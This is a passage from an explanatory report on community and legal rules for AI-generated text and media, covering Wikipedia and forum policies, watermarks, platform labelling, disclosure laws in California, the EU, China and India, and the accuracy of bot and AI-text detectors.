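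In the remaining case, an editor has an LLM write a draft, checks every statement against the sources and then rewrites the whole text by hand. The final wording is the editor's, so the text is not AI-written as defined here. But the selection and order of facts may still come from the LLM. An editor who starts from an LLM's draft of a politician's biography might correct every sentence and never discover that the draft left out a major scandal.

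The English guideline forbids using an LLM to generate article content and doesn't specify how much rewriting would make a generated draft acceptable. Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models says LLMs can be useful for purposes other than producing content, but drafting seems too close to producing content to qualify. The German policy allows research with AI, which might cover asking an LLM for a list of points to look into. LessWrong's rule is more permissive and would allow a thoroughly rewritten draft that met the forum's other conditions.

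The uncertainty affects people who want to follow the rules more than it affects enforcement, because no moderator could tell that a fully rewritten text began as an LLM's draft.

The English Wikipedia's guideline plainly forbids having an LLM rewrite a person's draft, even if the person chose all the facts. Stack Overflow also bans using an LLM to reword posts. These rules give more weight to the final wording than to the source of the ideas. That makes some sense, because readers see only the wording, and a small change to it can make a true statement false.

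### The accessibility objection

The strictest rules, which ban even AI-edited text, are hardest on people who know what they want to say but have trouble writing it. A programmer with dyslexia may understand a database problem better than anyone else in the thread and still write a paragraph that is hard to follow. Someone who types slowly because of an injury might prefer to give an LLM a few notes and let it write the sentences.

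On Wikipedia, much of the answer is that others can edit the text. If someone adds an accurate sentence with bad grammar, another volunteer can fix it in a few seconds without opening the source. A fluent sentence that misrepresents the source is much harder to catch. The copyediting exception covers most of what an editor with dyslexia would need. It covers less of what the person with the injury would need, because turning notes into prose is generation. Dictation software would not break the rule, though.

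This works less well on a forum, where other members usually can't edit a comment. The common reply there is that readers prefer a person's own imperfect English to an LLM's polished version. Many readers probably do, but others ignore or mock posts with mistakes. The people who write those posts know this, and a moderator with good grammar who tells them not to worry about theirs doesn't face the same risk.

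An exception for disabled members would help, but to use it they would have to tell strangers about a disability. A general allowance for correcting spelling and grammar, like the one on the English and German Wikipedias, avoids this because nobody has to explain why they need it.

A forum could ask non-native speakers to post their original text beneath the translation. This would give moderators some evidence that a person wrote the post, though not proof, since an LLM can write the original as easily as the translation. Bilingual readers could also point out mistakes. The rule would be kinder than telling these members to find another community, as r/opensource's moderators did, and it would take little extra effort from someone who had already written the post.

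## Labels on AI-generated posts, and laws on disclosure

A community that doesn't want to ban AI-generated content can ask members to label it. Unlike an account label, a content label can in principle cover a ChatGPT reply that a person pastes into a post. But the largest platforms mostly label pictures, sound and video, and only some disclosure laws cover text.

A post can get a label in three ways. The person posting can declare it, by switching on a setting or typing a tag such as "#ai". The platform can find a mark that the AI tool left in the file or the wording. Or the platform can run a classifier, a program that guesses from the content itself whether AI made it. A declaration can cover any kind of content, but it depends on the poster's honesty. A mark can reveal AI use that the poster didn't declare, unless someone has removed it. A classifier can work without a declaration or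 a mark, but it makes mistakes, particularly with text.

### How an image loses its history

Suppose the blender company's employee asks an image generator for a photograph of the blender to go with the recommendation. Most large AI companies' generators attach provenance metadata, which is information in the file about its origin. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A C2PA record names the tool that made the image, includes a code computed from the image data, and carries the toolmaker's digital signature. If someone alters the image without updating the record, the code no longer matches the image.

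The record is intact when the employee downloads the file, but it can be lost later. An editing program that supports C2PA will add an entry when the employee crops the picture, while an older one may save the picture without any record. Many messaging apps compress images and discard the metadata. A screenshot copies the picture into a new file without the record.

If the employee uploads the original file, the platform can read the record and put a label beside the post. It then usually makes smaller copies for display, often without the metadata, partly because metadata can reveal where someone took a photograph. The platform stores the label in its own database. When a reader saves the picture and posts it on another site, that site receives neither the record nor the label.

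An invisible watermark lasts better. Google's SynthID, for example, changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, but a detector can often still find the pattern after a screenshot or some compression. Massin (2026) says in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Google has worked on transparency tools with other AI developers, including Apple, ElevenLabs, NVIDIA and OpenAI. A site still needs the right detector, and someone who runs an open image generator on a home computer can usually switch off the step that adds a mark.

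### Watermarks in text

Text pasted into a comment box has no accompanying file that could hold a label, so any mark has to be in the words. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at many points several tokens would work equally well. A watermark slightly changes which of these the LLM picks.

In one widely studied method, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into two halves, with a new division at each step. The model leans towards one half. Someone who has the key can repeat the divisions and count how many tokens came from the favoured half. In a text of *n* tokens that nobody watermarked, the count *g* should be close to *n*/2. The detector measures how far it is from that:

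$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

If the model picks a favoured token 65% of the time, a 200-token passage contains about 130 of them, which gives a *z* of 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high by chance. A 40-token reply would contain about 26, which gives a *z* of 1.9, and about one in 25 unmarked replies would score that high by chance. The watermark is therefore more reliable in long posts than in short ones.

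Watermarks also harm writing most in short texts, because the model has fewer harmless choices to adjust. Two academics who helped draft the EU's code of practice on marking told Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the drafters discussed a threshold with the main AI companies and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Many forum replies are shorter than that, so they may carry no usable mark.

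Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models launched since 2 August 2026, wherever it offers them. Users can't turn the mark off, and it survives copying and pasting, according to GeekWire. The mark adds no hidden characters, and heavy editing can make it hard to detect. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reported the company's warnings that the mark doesn't prove Claude wrote a text, that quoting Claude can carry the mark into someone else's document, and that unmarked text wasn't necessarily written by a human.

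The larger problem for moderators is that the mark doesn't distinguish AI-written from AI-assisted text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press release could carry it even if a person wrote the draft and Claude only tidied or translated it. The English Wikipedia allows editors to use an LLM for basic copyediting, so a watermark in an article wouldn't show that anyone had broken the rule. It would be stronger evidence of a violation on Hacker News, which forbids AI-edited comments as well as AI-generated ones.

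Other companies that signed the code are adding their own watermarks. A moderator checking a suspicious post might have to try several detectors, and even if none found a watermark, the text could have come from an older model or one that doesn't add watermarks.

### What the platforms ask of posters

In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison of platform rules. They collected 2,518 web pages from 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025 and sorted the passages about AI-generated content by what each passage required.

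Of the 40 platforms, 27 had explicit rules on AI-generated content and 18 had a policy on disclosing or labelling it. Fourteen of those 18 had rules about disclosure by users, though two only encouraged it. The other four, including X and LinkedIn, did not ask users to disclose it but said they labelled content themselves. Nine platforms said they looked for metadata or watermarks, and five said they used classifiers.

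The rules of four large platforms looked like this in 2025, apart from X's penalty for war videos, which it announced in March 2026.

| Platform | What the poster must declare | What is exempt | What happens otherwise | Plain text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram, Threads) | Realistic video and realistic-sounding audio | Still images, though Meta labels those it detects | Meta adds the label and can penalise repeated failures | No |
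| TikTok | Realistic images, audio and video | Unrealistic content and minor edits | TikTok adds a label that the poster can't remove | No |
| YouTube | Anything a viewer could mistake for a real person, place, scene or event | Animation, special effects, clearly unrealistic scenes and help with production | YouTube can add the label and penalise repeated failures | No |
| X | Nothing in general | Most content | X labels what it detects, and suspends creators' revenue for undeclared AI videos of armed conflict | No |

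None of the four would require the blender employee to label the written recommendation. TikTok would require the employee to label the picture, whereas Meta would rely on its own detection to label it. These companies wrote their rules mainly to stop people from mistaking fake events for real ones, and a made-up opinion about a blender is a different kind of deception.

Rules on platforms for writers and artists depend more on who did the work. Medium and the Japanese art site Pixiv require labels on AI-generated text, though Medium exempts the use of AI for checking grammar, checking facts or helping with an outline. Pixiv applies its rule only where AI did all or most of the work, while TikTok's definition of AI-generated content includes anything modified by machine learning. A drawing with an AI-altered background could therefore count as AI-generated on TikTok but not on Pixiv.

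Enforcement is mild. Most platforms just add the missing label, and Gao and colleagues found only five that threatened further penalties for repeated failures, three of which belong to Meta. People whose own work is labeled by mistake often can't appeal, since only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to do so. The study covers what platforms said they did, and doesn't measure how many AI-generated posts received a label.

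### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta announced its approach to labelling in February 2024, according to *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026). In May it began to put "Made with AI" on posts whose metadata indicated the use of AI, and it found that year that the label could be misleading even when the metadata was read correctly.

Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. Some had used an AI tool in Adobe Photoshop to remove a speck or a small object, and the program had recorded this in the file. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on his photograph of a basketball game and couldn't remove it. He suspected that a change in how Adobe's cropping tool saved files had caused it.

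The metadata correctly showed that the photographer had used an AI tool, but "Made with AI" suggested that AI had generated the photo. On 1 July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which readers could click for an explanation. In September it moved the label into a menu on content that people had only edited with AI, but kept it visible on AI-generated content.

The new wording led to fewer false accusations, but it was also less informative. "AI info" could mean that AI had invented the whole scene or removed a speck of dust, and few people scrolling through a feed will open a menu to find out which. A text watermark that appears after a grammar check has the same problem. If forums ever display such watermarks, they would need a label that doesn't call the author's own work AI-generated.

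### What labels do to readers

Experiments suggest that readers take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK, each of whom saw 16 headlines. The label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline "false". In the second experiment, people distrusted the labeled headlines because they assumed AI had written them with no human supervision.

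This kind of label therefore disadvantages honest members. Readers will probably believe an accurate post less if the member who posted it discloses that an LLM translated it, and the member can avoid this by saying nothing.

Labels may do less to prevent manipulation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

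These results don't necessarily conflict. Readers have little besides the source by which to judge a headline, but they can assess the reasons in an argument whoever wrote it. A Reddit comment recommending a blender is somewhere in between, because it persuades largely through the writer's claim to own one. A label would undermine that claim, but neither study tested this kind of comment.

*Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared several labels on misleading AI-generated images in experiments with 7,579 Americans. All of the labels reduced belief in the posts' claims. Labels that only described how the image was made had little effect on whether people said they would like or share the post, so a platform that wants to slow the spread of a fake may need to label it as misleading.

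All three studies used surveys, in which participants look at what researchers show them and say what they would do. Someone scrolling through hundreds of posts may not notice the label. However, one expert quoted by Uuk pointed to evidence that engagement falls significantly once people know that AI made something, which would give anyone paid per view a reason not to disclose it.

### Four sets of legal duties

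Where no law applies, platforms can decide whether to ask for labels. The main disclosure laws differ in who must comply and whether they cover text.

| Law | Who has the duty | Is forum text covered? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot disclosure law | Whoever uses the bot | Yes, if a bot posts it to deceive people about a sale or an election | In force since 1 July 2019 |
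| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers and professional users | Providers must mark AI text invisibly, but visible labels are required only for some text of public interest | In force since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December for the marking of output from older systems |
| China's labelling measures | AI providers, platforms and users | Yes | In force since 1 September 2025 |
| India's rules on synthetic content | Platforms and services that offer AI tools, with declarations from users of large platforms | No, only sound and images | In force since 20 February 2026 |

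### California's test of intent

California's bot law, passed in 2018 as Senate Bill 1001, prohibits only certain deceptive uses of bots. It defines a bot as an automated online account on which all or substantially all of the actions or posts "are not the result of a person". Using a bot is unlawful only if the user intends to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. The user must also intend to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote. A user who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

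This law does not cover the employee who pastes in a blender recommendation by hand, because a person runs the account. It probably applies if the company gives the account to an AI agent that poses as a satisfied customer. It would not have covered the Serdar Argic posts on Usenet, even with proof that a program wrote them, because they had nothing to do with sales or elections. Nor would it cover the University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview, because the researchers wanted to change opinions, not to sell anything or win votes.

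The law places no duty on platforms and sets no penalty of its own. Public prosecutors would have to rely on the state's general law against unfair competition, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. They would also have to prove what the operator intended, which is difficult if they don't know who the operator is. No enforcement action has become widely known in the law's first seven years.

California has since passed a separate AI Transparency Act, which requires large AI providers to mark generated images, video and audio, but not text. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from January to August 2026. They also added a requirement that, starting in January 2027, large platforms detect provenance data and show it to users.

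### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts transparency duties on providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own names, and on deployers, which use those systems professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

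Providers have two duties that affect forums. One is to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The Commission's examples include AI bots on social networks. Simple rule-based replies don't count as AI, so a reminder bot is exempt. The duty also doesn't cover a person who copies a chatbot's answer into a thread, because readers are dealing with that person.

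The second duty is to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can read. Standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the user's material are exempt. Anthropic's watermark may therefore appear on text that the law doesn't require the company to mark, such as a grammar correction.

Deployers must put visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The label has to be clear without any special tool, so a machine-readable mark isn't enough.

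#### Which forum posts need a visible label

The EU's AI Act doesn't require labels on most posts by ordinary members. It exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the European Commission applies this exemption even to a deepfake that someone shares on social media in a personal capacity. For example, a gardener who has ChatGPT write a post about the town council's pesticide policy doesn't have to label it under EU law. Anyone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional, which would include many influencers.

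For professionals, public interest is a wide category that includes politics, public health, the environment, consumer safety, and economic, scientific or cultural developments that people might debate. The text can convey opinions as well as facts. It must be open to a fairly large number of unrelated readers, so a public forum qualifies but a small private chat group doesn't.

Advertising text is outside the duty unless it makes claims about subjects such as health, safety or sustainability. The blender company therefore wouldn't need to label an AI-written paragraph calling its product quiet and easy to clean, but it might need to label one saying the blender was safer for children than its rivals. The company would be the deployer in either case, as long as the employee was acting on its instructions.

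The generated photograph could need a label even if the paragraph didn't. The Commission counts a product image as a deepfake if it can mislead people about how the product looks, for example by making the product look better than it really does. A real photograph of the blender against an AI-generated kitchen would normally be acceptable.

#### The exception for human review

A deployer doesn't have to label text of public interest if someone has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

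The Commission expects the review to be done by someone with relevant knowledge, who must examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar or having a second AI system do the review isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the approval. The publisher also has to make the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find.

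This is a sensible compromise for a newspaper, which already has editors and a legal address. It could publish an AI-written summary of a council meeting without labeling it as AI-written, because its editor has checked the summary and can answer for it. On a forum meant for conversation between people, an unlabeled AI-written post reviewed in the same way could satisfy European law and still break the community's rule.

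A marketing firm that used invented members to publish a hundred posts about a diet would find the exception harder to use. The firm would have to check the medical claims and publicly name someone responsible for them, which would defeat the purpose of inventing the members.

The act might not have applied to the Zurich experiment at all. It excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the Commission extends this exclusion to their outputs. It is debatable whether the exclusion would cover researchers who used general-purpose models, but because it might, Article 50 may not have closed the gap the experiment exposed.

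#### What is in force, and who enforces it

The transparency duties began on schedule. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed the act's main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties, as Goodwin explained. Providers got four extra months to mark output from older systems, but deployers did not. Deployers must also label text they generated before August but published afterwards, if the rule covers it.

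The fine for breaching the transparency duties is up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For smaller businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

Enforcement has hardly begun. Poland's AI office opened on 28 October. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, described it as the first fully established national authority of its kind in the EU. The office can inspect companies, order them to stop using a system and impose fines. Common technical standards for the marks and their detection were still being prepared on the day the marking duty took full effect.

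For now, many companies rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. About 190 organisations have signed it, but GeekWire counted only 82 that signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show by other means that they do.

Article 50 doesn't make a platform responsible for labels merely because it hosts other people's posts. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve the marks they receive and help users see them. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and the possible measures it lists include prominently marking deceptive images, audio and video, but not text. If a provider watermarks a forum post, Article 50 doesn't specifically require the forum to look for the watermark.

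### China and India put more work on platforms

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content apply to everyone from the AI service to the person who posts. The service must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and, in many cases, must also add a visible one. For text, the visible label can be a notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function.

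Platforms have to check each file's metadata for the hidden label. If the metadata marks the file as AI-generated, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If there is no such metadata but the user declares that the file is AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither but the platform detects other signs of AI, it labels the file as suspected AI-generated. These three labels are more informative than a single "AI info" label because they show readers how good the evidence is.

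Pasted text seldom carries metadata, so a forum would have to rely mainly on declarations and detection. The measures also let users ask an AI service for output without a visible label. The service must first explain that the user becomes responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months. The measures prohibit removing or forging a label.

Gao and colleagues described China as the only country, at the time of their study, with nationwide rules requiring labels on every kind of AI-generated content in public online spaces. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China reported that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. This figure is little evidence of how accurate the enforcement was, because it doesn't show how many of the posts came from AI.

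India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. The amended rules' definition of synthetic content covers audio and visual material that depicts a person or event in a way that people could take for real. It doesn't cover plain text or routine editing that leaves the meaning unchanged. A service that lets people create synthetic content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, attach lasting metadata.

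In India, social media platforms with more than five million registered users must also ask users to declare synthetic content, use technical measures to check the declarations, and label content they confirm is synthetic. A platform that knowingly allows violations risks losing its protection from liability for users' posts. An earlier draft of the rules would have required a visual label to fill at least 10% of the image, but the government dropped this after industry objected.

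The risk of liability gives an Indian platform a strong reason to act, but it may also encourage too many labels. If the platform could lose its legal protection over a missing label but would only annoy a photographer with a wrong one, it will tend to label doubtful cases. Meta's experience in 2024 suggests that photographers will object to the wrong labels.

### Compelled speech and anonymity

The objections to disclosure laws are strongest in the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Someone who writes a bot to post political poems is also speaking, and a compulsory "I am a bot" label changes the work and may spoil a satire by revealing the joke.

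One reply is that governments already require many factual statements, such as ingredient lists on food. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, US governments have more freedom to require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in advertising. A rule that makes a company identify its sales bot is fairly easy to defend on that basis. The same rule is harder to defend for a private person's political bot, which is a good argument for the narrow test in California's law.

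Courts have been less receptive to broader laws. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election media, in a case brought by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris. The law allowed parody if it carried a label, but the required label would have filled Kohls's entire screen. The decision shows that legislators can't assume a label is always harmless, though it doesn't rule out a small, factual notice.

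Lamo and Calo (2019) argued in *Regulating Bot Speech* that a law requiring bots to identify themselves could unmask anonymous people. If an authority accuses an anonymous account of being an undisclosed bot, the owner's easiest defence is to reveal who they are. A dissident or an employee criticising a company may prefer to lose the account. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised similar concerns about early versions of California's bill, which would have made platforms investigate reports of bots. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

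Putting the duty on AI providers avoids some of this. According to Uuk, Anthropic states that its watermark carries no identifying information and that nobody can trace it to a person, an organisation or a conversation. Such a mark can show that Claude was probably involved in a post while the author stays anonymous. China's hidden labels offer less protection because they include the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Chinese services also have to register their users' real identities, so an authority might be able to trace the number to a person.

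European law protects anonymity less for AI agents than for people who paste AI-generated text. Under the Commission's guidelines, an agent should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. This is reasonable when an agent is negotiating a contract, because the other side needs to know who will be bound by it. But a person who posts under a pseudonym and lets an agent answer a few replies might have to choose between giving their real name and turning the agent off. It is unclear from the guidelines whether the pseudonym would be enough.

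## How bots and AI-written text are detected, and how often detection errs

Many people who break a rule against bots or AI-written text don't disclose it, and many posts carry no watermark that a forum can read, so platforms and moderators have to infer from the account or the text whether a post was automated or AI-written. An account that posts fifty times in a minute is almost certainly automated, but its speed doesn't show whether an LLM wrote the posts. A paragraph may read like ChatGPT whether a person pasted it in or an AI agent posted it.

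### Evidence about the account

Posting speed is the simplest sign of a bot. Nobody can read a long thread and type a 200-word reply in four seconds, although someone can paste one. An account that posts at all hours for a week, or always at exactly nine minutes past the hour, probably runs on a schedule. The platform can also see the internet address behind each request and some details of the device. If forty accounts use one device, a single person or company probably controls them. Coordinated posting is another sign, such as a dozen accounts praising the same product within minutes.

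All of these signs can mislead. Thousands of students may share one university's internet address, a night-shift worker may post at odd hours, and a shop owner may schedule announcements. Platforms therefore tend to combine many weak signs into a score. Moderators have less evidence, because they can read an account's public history but can't see its internet address or device.

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) reports that earlier research mostly found machine-generated posts by looking for accounts that behaved like bots. In 2014, for example, researchers at Indiana University released BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, which scored Twitter accounts on more than a thousand features, such as when they tweeted and who followed them. Other researchers found that it mistook some real people for bots, and Twitter's new API prices cut off its supply of fresh data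 in 2023. Its record with the Twitter bots of the 2010s is a poor guide to how well anyone can recognise an AI agent today.

Account evidence doesn't help when an employee pastes a single AI-written blender recommendation into Reddit from an old personal account. The only way to tell where the text came from is to examine its wording.

### How text detectors work

A text detector gives each text a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more AI-written text but also wrongly flags more human-written text, so a detector's catch rate means little without its false-positive rate.

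Some detectors are trained classifiers. The developer collects many texts labeled as written by people or by LLMs, and adjusts a neural network until it can tell the two groups apart. The research group Epoch AI describes Pangram, a commercial detector, as a classifier of this kind. To reduce false positives, Pangram's developer also looks for human texts that the classifier mistakes for AI writing and trains it on them. A classifier can still do badly on kinds of writing missing from its training data.

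Other detectors measure perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model. After "I plugged in the blender and it", a model might expect "worked" far more than "sulked". LLMs tend to pick likely words, while people more often pick unlikely ones. For a text of *n* tokens, where the model gives token *xᵢ* the probability *p(xᵢ)* after reading the tokens before it, the perplexity is:

$$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i)\right)$$

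If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Low perplexity suggests AI, but a famous speech also scores low because it appears so often in the model's training data. GPTZero, another commercial detector, uses both perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across the text.

Two open detectors, which anyone can download, refine this idea. Binoculars divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model finds another model's predictions. This allows for subjects on which any text would be surprising. Fast-DetectGPT compares the text's probability with what the model would expect if it had chosen the words itself:

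$$d = \frac{\sum_i \ln p(x_i) - \sum_i \mu_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

Here *μᵢ* and *σᵢ²* are the average and variance of the log-probability over the tokens the model could have generated at that point. A high *d* means the text's words are at least as likely as the model's typical output, which suggests that an LLM wrote them.

### Why short posts are hard

As with a watermark, chance affects a detector's score more in a short text than in a long one. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) worked out what happens when someone sets a threshold on long texts and applies it to short ones. If human writing has the same average score at every length, a threshold that flags 1% of human texts of 200 tokens will flag this share of human texts of *n* tokens:

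$$1 - \Phi\left(2.33\sqrt{n/200}\right)$$

*Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

One test of open detectors used human-written encyclopedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, and AI text from two small open models. A Binoculars threshold set to flag 5% of 200-token human passages flagged 29% of 10-token ones. For a simpler detector that used only the average log-probability, the rate fell to 1%, because human text scored lower on average when it was short. As a result, the detector also caught very little AI text.

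Setting a separate threshold for each text length fixes the false positives but doesn't make short texts easier to identify, as the catch rates show when each threshold is set to flag about 5% of human passages.

| Length | AI text caught by Binoculars | AI text caught by average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 11% | 4% |
| 50 tokens | 22% | 10% |
| 100 tokens | 29% | 21% |
| 200 tokens | 59% | 36% |

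Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector not classify a text that is too short. They estimate that the simpler detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of AI text. They didn't test commercial detectors, some of which do much better on short passages.

### Edited and translated posts

Edited text is hard to classify partly because "AI-written" can be defined in different ways. If an LLM wrote 40% of a post, the post counts as AI-written under a 30% limit but not under a 50% limit. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write short texts, mostly with an LLM's help, and recorded which words came from the person and which from the LLM. They found that detectors often do well under one definition and badly under another.

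Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested two detectors on texts that people had written with an LLM. A free, open version of Pangram flagged 94% of them, and Binoculars flagged 34%. The LLM had typically written about three quarters of the words. A forum that forbids all AI editing would prefer the results from this version of Pangram, but one that lets members revise an LLM's draft might consider many of its flags mistakes.

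Human editing can also change a detector's result. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers, before and after professional editing. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as human-written, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% of the originals and 32% of the edited versions. For MAGE, a trained classifier, the share fell from 17% to 8%. Across the 13 detectors, false-positive rates on the originals ranged from 0% to 100%. One author works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

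A flag on a translated post is ambiguous too, because the detector may have correctly recognised an LLM's wording in a post that a person wrote in Portuguese and an LLM translated. A bilingual moderator could run a detector on the original, but detectors are often weaker in languages other than English. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, the open Pangram caught 36% of non-English AI text, and the commercial Pangram 4 caught 71% of the same texts. One public detector flagged 81% of human-written Kazakh passages as AI, according to *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026).

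#### The 2023 finding on non-native writers

In 2023 Stanford researchers reported that detectors flagged English essays by non-native speakers more often than essays by native speakers. This may be because people writing in a second language keep to common words and standard sentences, which lowers perplexity. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) describes this explanation as plausible but the evidence of bias as not yet sufficient.

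The Stanford figures are for detectors from 2023, so they don't describe current ones. Park and colleagues' results suggest that the risk depends heavily on the detector. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts by non-native speakers, while a classifier from 2019 flagged 93% of the same manuscripts.

In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a detector from the same family as that classifier flagged only 1.7% of 59,947 Reddit posts. An error rate measured on academic papers is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by others. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may really have been AI-generated.

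### How commercial detectors did in 2025 and 2026

Two recent studies tested the same three commercial detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human passages, from short reviews to novel excerpts, and matching passages from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Epoch AI tested the detectors' June 2026 versions on 495 human passages of about 500 words and on AI passages from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranges below run from the model that was easiest to detect to the hardest, with each detector's threshold at the midpoint of its scale.

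| Detector | Human text flagged, 2025 | AI text missed, 2025 | Human text flagged, 2026 | AI text missed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1–3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% | 0% | 1% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% | 4% | 0.3% |

The 2026 miss rates are for AI passages written from a short, plain prompt. When the models imitated a particular author, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. All three did worst on scientific writing. The plain-prompt results therefore don't show how well a detector will catch text that someone has adapted to a particular voice.

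Pangram produced no false positives on 495 independent passages in 2026, but a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6% could plausibly give the same result. The passages also came from established writers, whose prose may differ from typical forum comments.

The blender recommendation would resemble an Amazon review. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on reviews that averaged about 80 words. With thresholds chosen to suit these texts, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human reviews, Originality.ai 1.7% and GPTZero 2.4%. Pangram missed at most 0.5% of the AI reviews from any model, and GPTZero missed up to 5%. On reviews under 50 words, GPTZero missed up to 13% and Pangram up to 1.5%. Originality.ai gave no score for some of the shortest passages.

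Pangram also ranked first among seven detectors, ahead of GPTZero, in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026). However, Pangram 4 and the open Pangram are different products. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare, and it flagged two as AI-written. They set the open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human text in benchmarks, but it flagged 4.5% of old English web pages and 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered them.

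Layout can also cause errors in the commercial version. The Wiki Education Foundation ran 3,078 new Wikipedia articles by its participants through Pangram, which flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT's release. The foundation reported in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that Pangram was less reliable on bibliographies and outlines. Forum posts often contain lists, links and quotations, so they might cause similar errors. Pangram gave the foundation free use of its service.

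GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays written before ChatGPT. False positives were rare when only the "AI" label counted, but noticeably more common when "mixed" counted too. Also accepting GPTZero's less confident results raised its false-positive rate about tenfold. A moderator who treats every "mixed" result as a violation is therefore using a much less reliable test than the published figures suggest.

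### What human readers notice

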